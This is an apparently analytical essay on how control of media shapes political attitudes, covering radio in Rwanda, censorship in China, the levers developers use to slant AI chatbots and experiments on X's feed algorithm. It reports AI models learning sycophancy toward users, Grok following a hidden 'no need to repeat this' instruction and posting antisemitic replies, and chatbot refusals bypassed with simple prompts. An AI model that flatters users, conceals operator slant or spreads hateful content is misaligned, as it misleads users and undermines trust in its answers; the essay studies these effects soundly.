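Rwanda is hilly, so RTLM's reception varied from one village to the next. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares reception with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence, about 509,000 in total. Where a village's RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between villages), 12% to 13% more people took part. The paper attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, a tenth of the total, to the station. Reception of another station, which did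 not incite violence, had no effect. RTLM added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it and 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages, probably because militiamen recruited there in person.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that reception is a poor guide to who was listening. A third of households owned radios, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only a fifth of the population had reception. People in the region often listened with neighbours or carried radios to their fields, which in Rwanda tend to be on slopes with a better signal. One militiaman spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then came down and told everyone what he had heard. Danning's statistical model predicted the violence in villages held back from the analysis just as well without radio reception as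 with it.

Other research also suggests that radio played a smaller part in the genocide. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the same data by commune, a larger district, and found no significant link between radio coverage and killing. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators, most of whom had joined because local people recruited them face to face. He also points out that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing.

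These objections weaken the estimate but do not refute it. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the villages would differ less in exposure than the data imply, which would normally hide a real effect. Even if the broadcasts caused a tenth of the violence, they might add little to a prediction of it. But the hills that block a signal also affect where people live and work, so the errors may not be random. RTLM probably drew some people into the killing, but the figure of 51,000 is much less certain than it looks.

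The station could also draw people into the killing without making them hate the Tutsi more. It told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing, that they could take their victims' property, and that Hutus who refused to join in were enemies too. Militias did murder thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. In La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott's framework, this changed the material payoff of taking part, and people could respond out of greed or fear with the values they already had.

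### Censorship and demand in China

A government can also use its control to keep information out. The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites. In an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave a random selection of the students 18 months of free access to software for getting around the block. Nearly half of those offered the software never activated it. Almost none of those who did spent time on the blocked news sites, and their political views hardly changed.

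Chen and Yang gave other students the same software and also encouraged them to use it. For four months, they could win small rewards in quizzes whose answers were in foreign news reports. The students began reading the reports and continued after the quizzes ended. Some later paid to keep their access. They came to trust the government less, expected the economy to do worse, and were more inclined to leave China. Other citizens might respond differently, since these students attended good universities.

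The block therefore worked without being impenetrable. Most of the students could have paid for similar software before the experiment, but few had. The quizzes showed that students wanted the news once they knew what it was like, so censorship seems to have kept demand low by preventing people from finding out what they were missing. Lukes's second dimension of power, keeping a question from coming up, had worked on them without any need for persuasion.

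A television channel outside a government's control does not necessarily undermine that government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that it made them more content with the communist regime, apparently because they watched it for entertainment. In Russia in 1999, by contrast, opposition parties won more votes where people could watch NTV, then the only national station outside the government's control. Russians already watched news on NTV, so they did not need to seek it out.

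### The case that mass persuasion is weak

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most accounts of propaganda assume. He reasons that if people had evolved to believe whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them, and listeners would have done better to stop listening. Communication could survive only because people check a message against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker deserves trust. On this view, propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they already think, or gives them an excuse for what they already want to do.

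Considerable evidence suggests that campaigns rarely change whom people vote for in general elections. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. Only about 8% switched from one candidate to the other, and the campaign mostly reinforced existing loyalties. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people chose in American general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and referendums, where voters could not simply follow their party.

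The anti-Semitic broadcasts in Germany fit Mercier's view very well. So does research cited by Danning, which found that Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists. The stations were broadcasting for Serbs and presumably offended Croatian listeners. The evidence from Rwanda is also consistent with Mercier's view, since people who learn that looting will go unpunished are acting on information.

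German voting is harder for Mercier to explain. Radio slowed the Nazis' growth under one controller and helped them under another. He could reply that it moved only people with weak loyalties. This is probably true, but such voters often decide elections. The Chinese students also moved away from the views they had grown up with. Mercier could say that they had found a credible source and sensibly updated their beliefs. If so, the government had been influencing them all along by controlling which credible sources they encountered.

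The campaign experiments measure only what one more leaflet or phone call adds when voters have already heard from both sides for months. Someone who controls a channel can repeat a message every day for years and decide what viewers hear from the other side, so a whole channel could have a modest effect even if an extra leaflet has none. I think the sceptics are right that broadcasters cannot change opinions at will, and no one in these studies had anything like the power of Lewis's conditioners.

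### When control gave influence

Controlling a broadcaster gave little influence without an audience, and political content rarely attracted one by itself. RTLM played popular music and broadcast gossip and phone-in shows. Mediaset had entertained Italians for a decade before it broadcast news. The Chinese students had access to plenty of political news but ignored it until someone gave them a reason to look at it.

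Owners and governments had less influence when they faced competition. Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels, and Martin and Yurukoglu calculate that cable news could sway elections far more if one owner held all the channels. The Weimar government and the Nazis each had a near-monopoly on German radio, but the Nazis' anti-Semitic broadcasts backfired in some places even though no rival station could reply.

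Controllers also achieved more when they worked with what the audience already wanted or feared. They could confirm a prejudice, get sympathisers to vote, or announce that a crime would go unpunished. In Rwanda, people then spread the message beyond the transmitter's reach. But the students in Chen and Yang's study told their roommates only a little of what they had read, too little for a few curious readers to defeat the censorship.

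Most of these effects were on votes, party membership and violence, which can change while a person's values stay the same. The Italian results come closest to showing a lasting change in outlook, since they persisted for more than twenty years and carried over to a new party. Berlusconi had not planned that change, and it later helped one of his opponents.

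## How the people who run an AI system set what it favours

Broadcasters control what they air through editors and presenters, but the people who run an AI system shape what it favours by acting on the system itself, at five main points.

| Point of control | What the controller supplies | Speed and cost | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A very large collection of text | Weeks or months, very expensive | Usually little about which texts went in |
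| Post-training | Example answers, and ratings of answers | Slower and dearer than a prompt, usually cheaper than pre-training | The model's behaviour, but rarely the examples or the raters' instructions |
| Written principles | A document on how the model should behave | Quick to write, but takes effect only through training | The document, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | A few lines or pages of instructions | Minutes, almost free | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it or someone leaks it |
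| Filters and search | Rules on what to block and where to look | Fast and fairly cheap | Refusals and cited sources, but not the rules |

### The text a model learns from

Developers choose which websites, books and languages go into pre-training. This choice affects what the model knows and which opinions it associates with which subjects. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues found that the political slant of a model's training text predicted the model's answers on contested topics.

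Pre-training is nevertheless a clumsy way to promote particular values. A controller would need a great deal of slanted text to outweigh the rest of the training text, and would not know whether it had worked until training ended. Correcting a mistake could mean paying to repeat much of the training.

### Training on preferred answers

A model fresh from pre-training may respond to a question about the capital of France by asking for the capital of Germany instead of answering. Post-training can correct this with far less material than pre-training needs. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that about 13,000 example answers, and in one case only 1,000, were enough to teach a model to follow instructions on subjects the examples never mentioned.

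Developers have the model write four to nine answers to the same question, and human raters rank them. A separate program learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 questions. Some developers now have another AI model do much of the rating.

A developer who wanted a more patriotic model would not have to write an answer about every war. A few thousand examples might be enough for the model to extend the pattern to wars they didn't cover. But models also learn patterns that developers did not intend. For example, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy.

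### Seven models before and after post-training

Some developers publish a model's weights both before post-training (the base model) and after it (the chat model). In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs, three from Western companies (Meta, Google and Mistral) and four from Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). They gave each model short stories about a clash between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the defenders shoot it down, killing the crew. One government blames a navigation error and the other says the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country, A or B, acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably.

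Bladon and Bent wrote 79 stories, filled in the names of the 28 pairs that eight countries can form, and asked the questions in English, French and Chinese. They also swapped the order of the countries, so that a mere habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Their main results use the 31 stories in which the answers to the two questions usually fitted together. They did not count answers but read off the probability that the model gave to each letter, and expressed it in log-odds:

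log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Before post-training, the log-odds of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 siding with China rather than the other country were −0.15, a probability of about 46%. After post-training, they were 2.91, a probability of about 95%. The odds of siding with China had risen about 21-fold.

The other Chinese models changed much less. These are their English results, converted in the same way:

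| Model | Sides with China before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 38% | 33% |

All three Western models moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04 in log-odds. The larger shift would reduce a 50% chance to 12%. Post-training therefore moved the models of six of the seven companies, all except 01.AI, in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region.

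Qwen's leaning was as strong in stories about trade and airspace as in stories about sovereignty and nuclear weapons. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, the highest and Bretherland, which sounds English, the lowest.

The pattern across companies is less certain. Seven coin tosses would give a split of six to one or more lopsided about one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce the result only about 3 times in 100. Zhipu's base model also behaved so unlike the other six that it may already have had some post-training. And a shift away from China doesn't show that a model favours its developer's country. The French company Mistral's chat model sided with France only 19% of the time in English and 61% of the time in French, although in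 English it gave so little probability to either answer letter that the comparison is shaky.

The comparison also does not show what anyone intended. Training a model to be polite or helpful could change which countries it favours as a side effect, and companies disclose too little to rule this out. Some base models may also have had preferences that a multiple-choice question could not detect. All seven models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the largest commercial systems may differ. Qwen is still good evidence that a strong national leaning can appear at a stage the developer closely controls.

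### Political figures in six languages

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared finished models on a less artificial task. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the 19 models it compared, such as GPT-4o and Grok 1.5, date from 2024 or earlier, and most of their makers have since released several newer ones.

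The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive. The first step resembles ordinary use, since a user who asks about the whistleblower Edward Snowden would see only the description, not the rating.

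Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Russian models gave more favourable ratings to supporters of Russia and the Soviet Union. The contrast was sharpest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much higher.

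These differences could come from the training text, from post-training or from laws on what models may say, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the grading. The study's title, "Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators", fits the differences between countries better than those between companies. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the range of American models, as their reputations would suggest, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

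### Written principles

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own as a constitution. Raters and AI models apply these documents during post-training, so an edit affects a model only after the developer trains on it. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, pointed to the Model Spec's rule that ChatGPT should "assume an objective point of view". Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its model, Claude, should treat people across the political spectrum fairly and, by default, keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Companies that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

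Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders dispute them and check whether the model follows them, but someone still has to decide which issues are divisive and which are settled. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to choose what to emphasise.

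Timoneda tested how six systems draw this line. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which users revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk before asking a question. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave users much the same answer whatever their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with whoever was asking, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, and Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Even-handedness hardly explains that difference in Claude's answers, so it probably came from something other than the written principles. All six systems were able to agree with users, and did so when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

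### The system prompt

An operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights, and the new instructions take effect in the next conversation. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X.

In June 2025, after a user complained that Grok was too progressive, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media opinions were biased and added, "No need to repeat this to the user" (quoted in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*). This is hidden influence in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, although xAI published the prompt and journalists soon found the line.

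The New York Times measured the effect in September 2025 by putting 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the version of 16 May declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt that encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, Grok named the left.

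By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025, quoting the Times). Nothing suggests that xAI wanted the leftward shift. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the instructions probably caused most of the slant.

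A prompt cannot always undo what training has done. Although nobody had told Qwen in the conversation to favour China, its probability of calling China's conduct the more justified was 96%. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible whatever the countries involved, that probability fell only to 80%.

### Filters and search sources

When a filter blocks a question or an answer, users usually cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the filter or from the model's training. Refusals can also depend on the language of the question. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian, compared with 19% of those asked in English.

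Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so whoever decides where they look also influences what they say. In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped using results that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI co-founder said an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press,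 Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so a business deal may affect a model's politics without anyone planning it.

Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, then repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, chose the Republican once, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat three times. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Parikh as concluding that GPT's choice was already largely in its weights, while Grok's depended on its search terms and sources. Convovo also found that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These may have been instructions from xAI, which could have guided the searches.

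A company that controls an AI system can also write the sources that AI systems cite. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by xAI's own language model. Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Grokipedia's version of the sentence introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". According to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. When the system citing it belongs to another company, xAI may influence answers from a model it does not control.

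### What limits control

Instructions can have side effects that the operator does not want. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had mistakenly restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it gave hateful replies to hateful posts. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

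Models also have leanings that nobody seems to have chosen. Researchers gave 26 models a political questionnaire, and 25 of them scored as left-wing and libertarian. In June 2026 The Washington Post tested several chatbots, including one that Gab sells to conservatives. Gab's chatbot made only a left-leaning argument in 50% of its answers and only a right-leaning one in 3%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Grok, after three years of complaints from its owner, Elon Musk, still gave 40% left-leaning answers and 33% right-leaning ones, and presented both sides in the rest. On transgender rights it took only the right-leaning side, which is Musk's position, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention on that topic. Musk seems to have had more success changing Grok's answers on particular issues than changing its politics as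 a whole.

A leaning set in one language may not carry over to another. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for their opinions of the leaders of 197 countries. The models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the claim that young people need strict discipline and the will to fight for their country at 2.67 out of 6 in English and 4 in Mandarin. Anthropic probably did not intend its model to be more authoritarian for Chinese speakers.

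A single word in a request can change a model's response. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming the language. The models often guessed a language instead of asking which was meant, and the guess varied with the word. When the request was in Ukrainian, the models translated into Russian. No model defaulted to its developer's language, so this study found no sign of the national loyalty that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen. A developer would struggle to foresee how a model will handle such odd requests.

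Public exposure also limits control, because an owner can lose users and credibility when people notice a slant. In May 2025 an xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt. Grok repeated the idea in public, and xAI quickly removed the line. After the Hitler episode the company published its new prompt, but a week after the antisemitic posts it restored the instruction to be politically incorrect.

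A change can be hard to detect when it affects only some users. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, which he tested in July 2026. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. Grok's average position barely moved, so a test that didn't account for users' politics would have missed the change. No single user could have seen it either, because each user sees only their own conversations.

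### Whether forced choices measure real use

Much of this evidence comes from forced-choice questions, which make a model pick one of a few fixed answers. Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. It used the developer interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what its users experience. The company had earlier told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed detectable political bias.

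OpenAI measured that figure itself, using its own definition of bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the overall share can be tiny even if the political ones are noticeably slanted. Parikh also got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts, and the recommendations largely matched his earlier results. He worries more about people who ask a chatbot which issues matter in an election, where the same leanings could affect the answer even if the chatbot doesn't recommend a candidate.

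Forced choices can exaggerate or hide a leaning. When Bladon and Bent let the models reason for a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's probability of siding with China fell from 95% to 70%, and its final picks split almost evenly. The probability for Zhipu's model fell from nearly even, at 48%, to 8%. In another study, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A questionnaire item such as "the rich should pay more tax" leaves out the costs and details that voters have to consider in a referendum.

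Forced-choice questions are therefore a reasonable way to test whether a controller's decision changed a model at all, provided that researchers ask the same questions before and after the decision. They are a poor measure of how much slant users will encounter. Open-ended tasks like Buyl's descriptions measure this better, and Timoneda's conversations better still, because real users reveal who they are before they ask about politics.

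## How feed algorithms change political attitudes

About a quarter of American adults name social media as their main source of news, and feed algorithms determine which posts they see first. Fear of Chinese influence over TikTok's feed was one reason the United States forced the sale of the app's American business. Outside researchers have learned more about the effects of controlling a feed from X, formerly Twitter, than from any other platform.

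### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the platform, as X explains in the notes to its published code. A model based on Grok then predicts how likely this user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The system combines the predictions into a score:

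score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight that X gives to that reaction. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, after some adjustments. For example, a post from an account the user doesn't follow loses a quarter of its score.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predicted reactions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Suppose that two posts are competing for the top of a user's feed and that only likes and replies count:

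| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| An attack on a politician | 5% | 3% | 0.175 | 0.085 |

With X's actual weight of 5, the attack comes first, but lowering the weight to 2 would put the photo first. An engineer could make this change without thinking about politics, and it would apply to every user's feed.

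A one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the attack would subtract 0.234 points, more than the attack's entire score. The weight on reports is so large because people rarely report anything. It is multiplied by the predicted chance that one user will report a post, so an actual report does not cancel out 468 likes, although many people have misread the code that way.

X can also filter posts without changing the weights. Its code includes a rule, written to comply with Brazilian electoral law, that keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that platforms often adjust their weights. An experiment on a feed therefore measures only the algorithm in use at the time.

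### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from the accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without needing X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

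Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for about half of the smaller group and off for about half of the larger one. These were the results at the end, with small differences due to rounding:

| Feed before → during the experiment | Gave priority to Republican issues | Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | Had a negative view of Zelensky |
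|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also moved opinion in the conservative direction, by 5.5 points on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and by 7.4 points on Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on any of these.

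The sizes of the effects are uncertain because only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed. The effect on views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. But the effects are unlikely to be flukes, because an index of all the questions on policy and current events also shifted, and chance alone would produce a shift that large only about four times in a thousand.

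The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing side as distinct from disagreement over policy. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, and most of the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure of this.

These results concern attitudes, and people's values may not have changed. Several attitudes did move together, but the survey took place while people were still using their assigned feeds, and nobody checked how long the changes lasted.

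The political mix of the two feeds was fairly similar. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up about a third of both. The difference was larger for news organisations, whose posts made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists and entertainers filled much of that gap.

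Gauthier and colleagues think that the effect of switching the algorithm on persists because it changes whom people follow. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Most users who switched the algorithm off had presumably made such choices long before, and they went on following the same accounts, which may explain why switching it off did not undo its influence.

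The table fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. But the long-term users might always have been somewhat more conservative, and the researchers could not observe them when they first started using it.

The people who began on the chronological feed had also chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways that a survey does not measure, such as how much they like to be in control. They may therefore react to the algorithm differently from a typical user, which could explain part of the difference between the effects of switching it on and switching it off.

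### Why the Meta experiment found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw a different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no detectable change in their political attitudes or polarisation over periods of up to three months. Many people concluded that feed algorithms have little political influence.

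But the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off had no effect on X either. An algorithm can change people's attitudes when they first use it, but removing it later may not reverse the change if they keep following the accounts it recommended, so both findings can be right.

Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether are consistent with this. People who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, and leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the result fell short of the significance threshold set in advance.

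Facebook's algorithm may also have had less political effect than X's in the first place. To find out, researchers would have to switch it on for Facebook users who had never had an algorithmic feed, and they would be hard to find.

None of these experiments measures how an algorithm affects the people who write posts. If angry posts reach more readers, some writers will learn to write angrier posts, which will then appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds would miss this effect because both groups of users read the angrier posts.

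### Engagement and what users say they want

The weights on X reward engagement, such as likes and replies. People react to tweets they want to see, but also to tweets that annoy them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared users' reactions with what they wanted to see in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

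Users judged the algorithm's political tweets much angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. The tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and users said reading them made them feel worse about their opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it kept their attention partly with political tweets they would rather not have seen.

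Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out people from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became calmer without excluding the other side. However, they had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, while a platform has millions.

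In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users on the 19 values in a revised version of Schwartz's theory. They used a language model to detect the same values in posts from accounts the users followed. They calculated how closely the users' rankings of the values matched the rankings in the posts, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match).

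People follow accounts that roughly share their values, but the algorithm tends to promote the posts from those accounts that match their values least. The match between users' values and those in the available posts was 0.30, while the match with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The match with the promoted values was lower for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

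Replies may explain this. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore receive more of them and argue with those too. The study did not test this feedback loop causally, and its data on likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people.

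Giving users what they say they want need not be bad for business. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to read the recommendations based on their actual choices, and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Many platforms already ask some users whether a post interested them and use the answers in ranking, although engagement still has the most weight.

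Another option is to let users set the weights. Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a tool for this, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). A user who cares about nature and dislikes displays of wealth can tell the tool so, and it reorders the feed to match. In two experiments with about 400 people in total, the resulting feeds were very different from feeds ranked by engagement. A tool like this takes some control away from the platform's owner, but people might use it to avoid anyone with different values.

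### Whether X's owner intended the shift

Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment, and a year later he endorsed Trump. The experiment can't show whether he had biased the algorithm, because it measured what the algorithm did and not the reasons for it.

Evidence also suggests that the tilt predates Musk's ownership. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts an earlier study in which Twitter staff and academics compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of about two million users. They found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Twitter's management at the time had no obvious reason to want this tilt.

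Ranking posts by engagement could by itself tilt a feed toward conservative posts. If Democrats reply to conservative posts more than Republicans reply to liberal ones, an algorithm that rewards replies will promote conservative posts whoever owns the platform. Musk could still have added to the tilt, or noticed it and left it alone. Either way, he had the power to change the algorithm's weights.

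His motive matters mainly for predicting whether the tilt will last. An accidental tilt could disappear the next time engineers adjust the weights for another reason, but an owner who wanted the tilt would probably restore it.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and rearranged it before they saw it, with a delay of about three seconds.

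A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of an average feed was hostile by this standard. For some participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Two comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

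After a week, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a platform could probably adjust feeds in this way without many users noticing.

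Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with about three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the opposing party. This comparison makes a small change sound large. The data are also compatible with an effect close to zero. The final survey came only a day after the experiment, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades. Participants who saw more hostile posts felt angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the difference in mood was gone when researchers asked again at the end.

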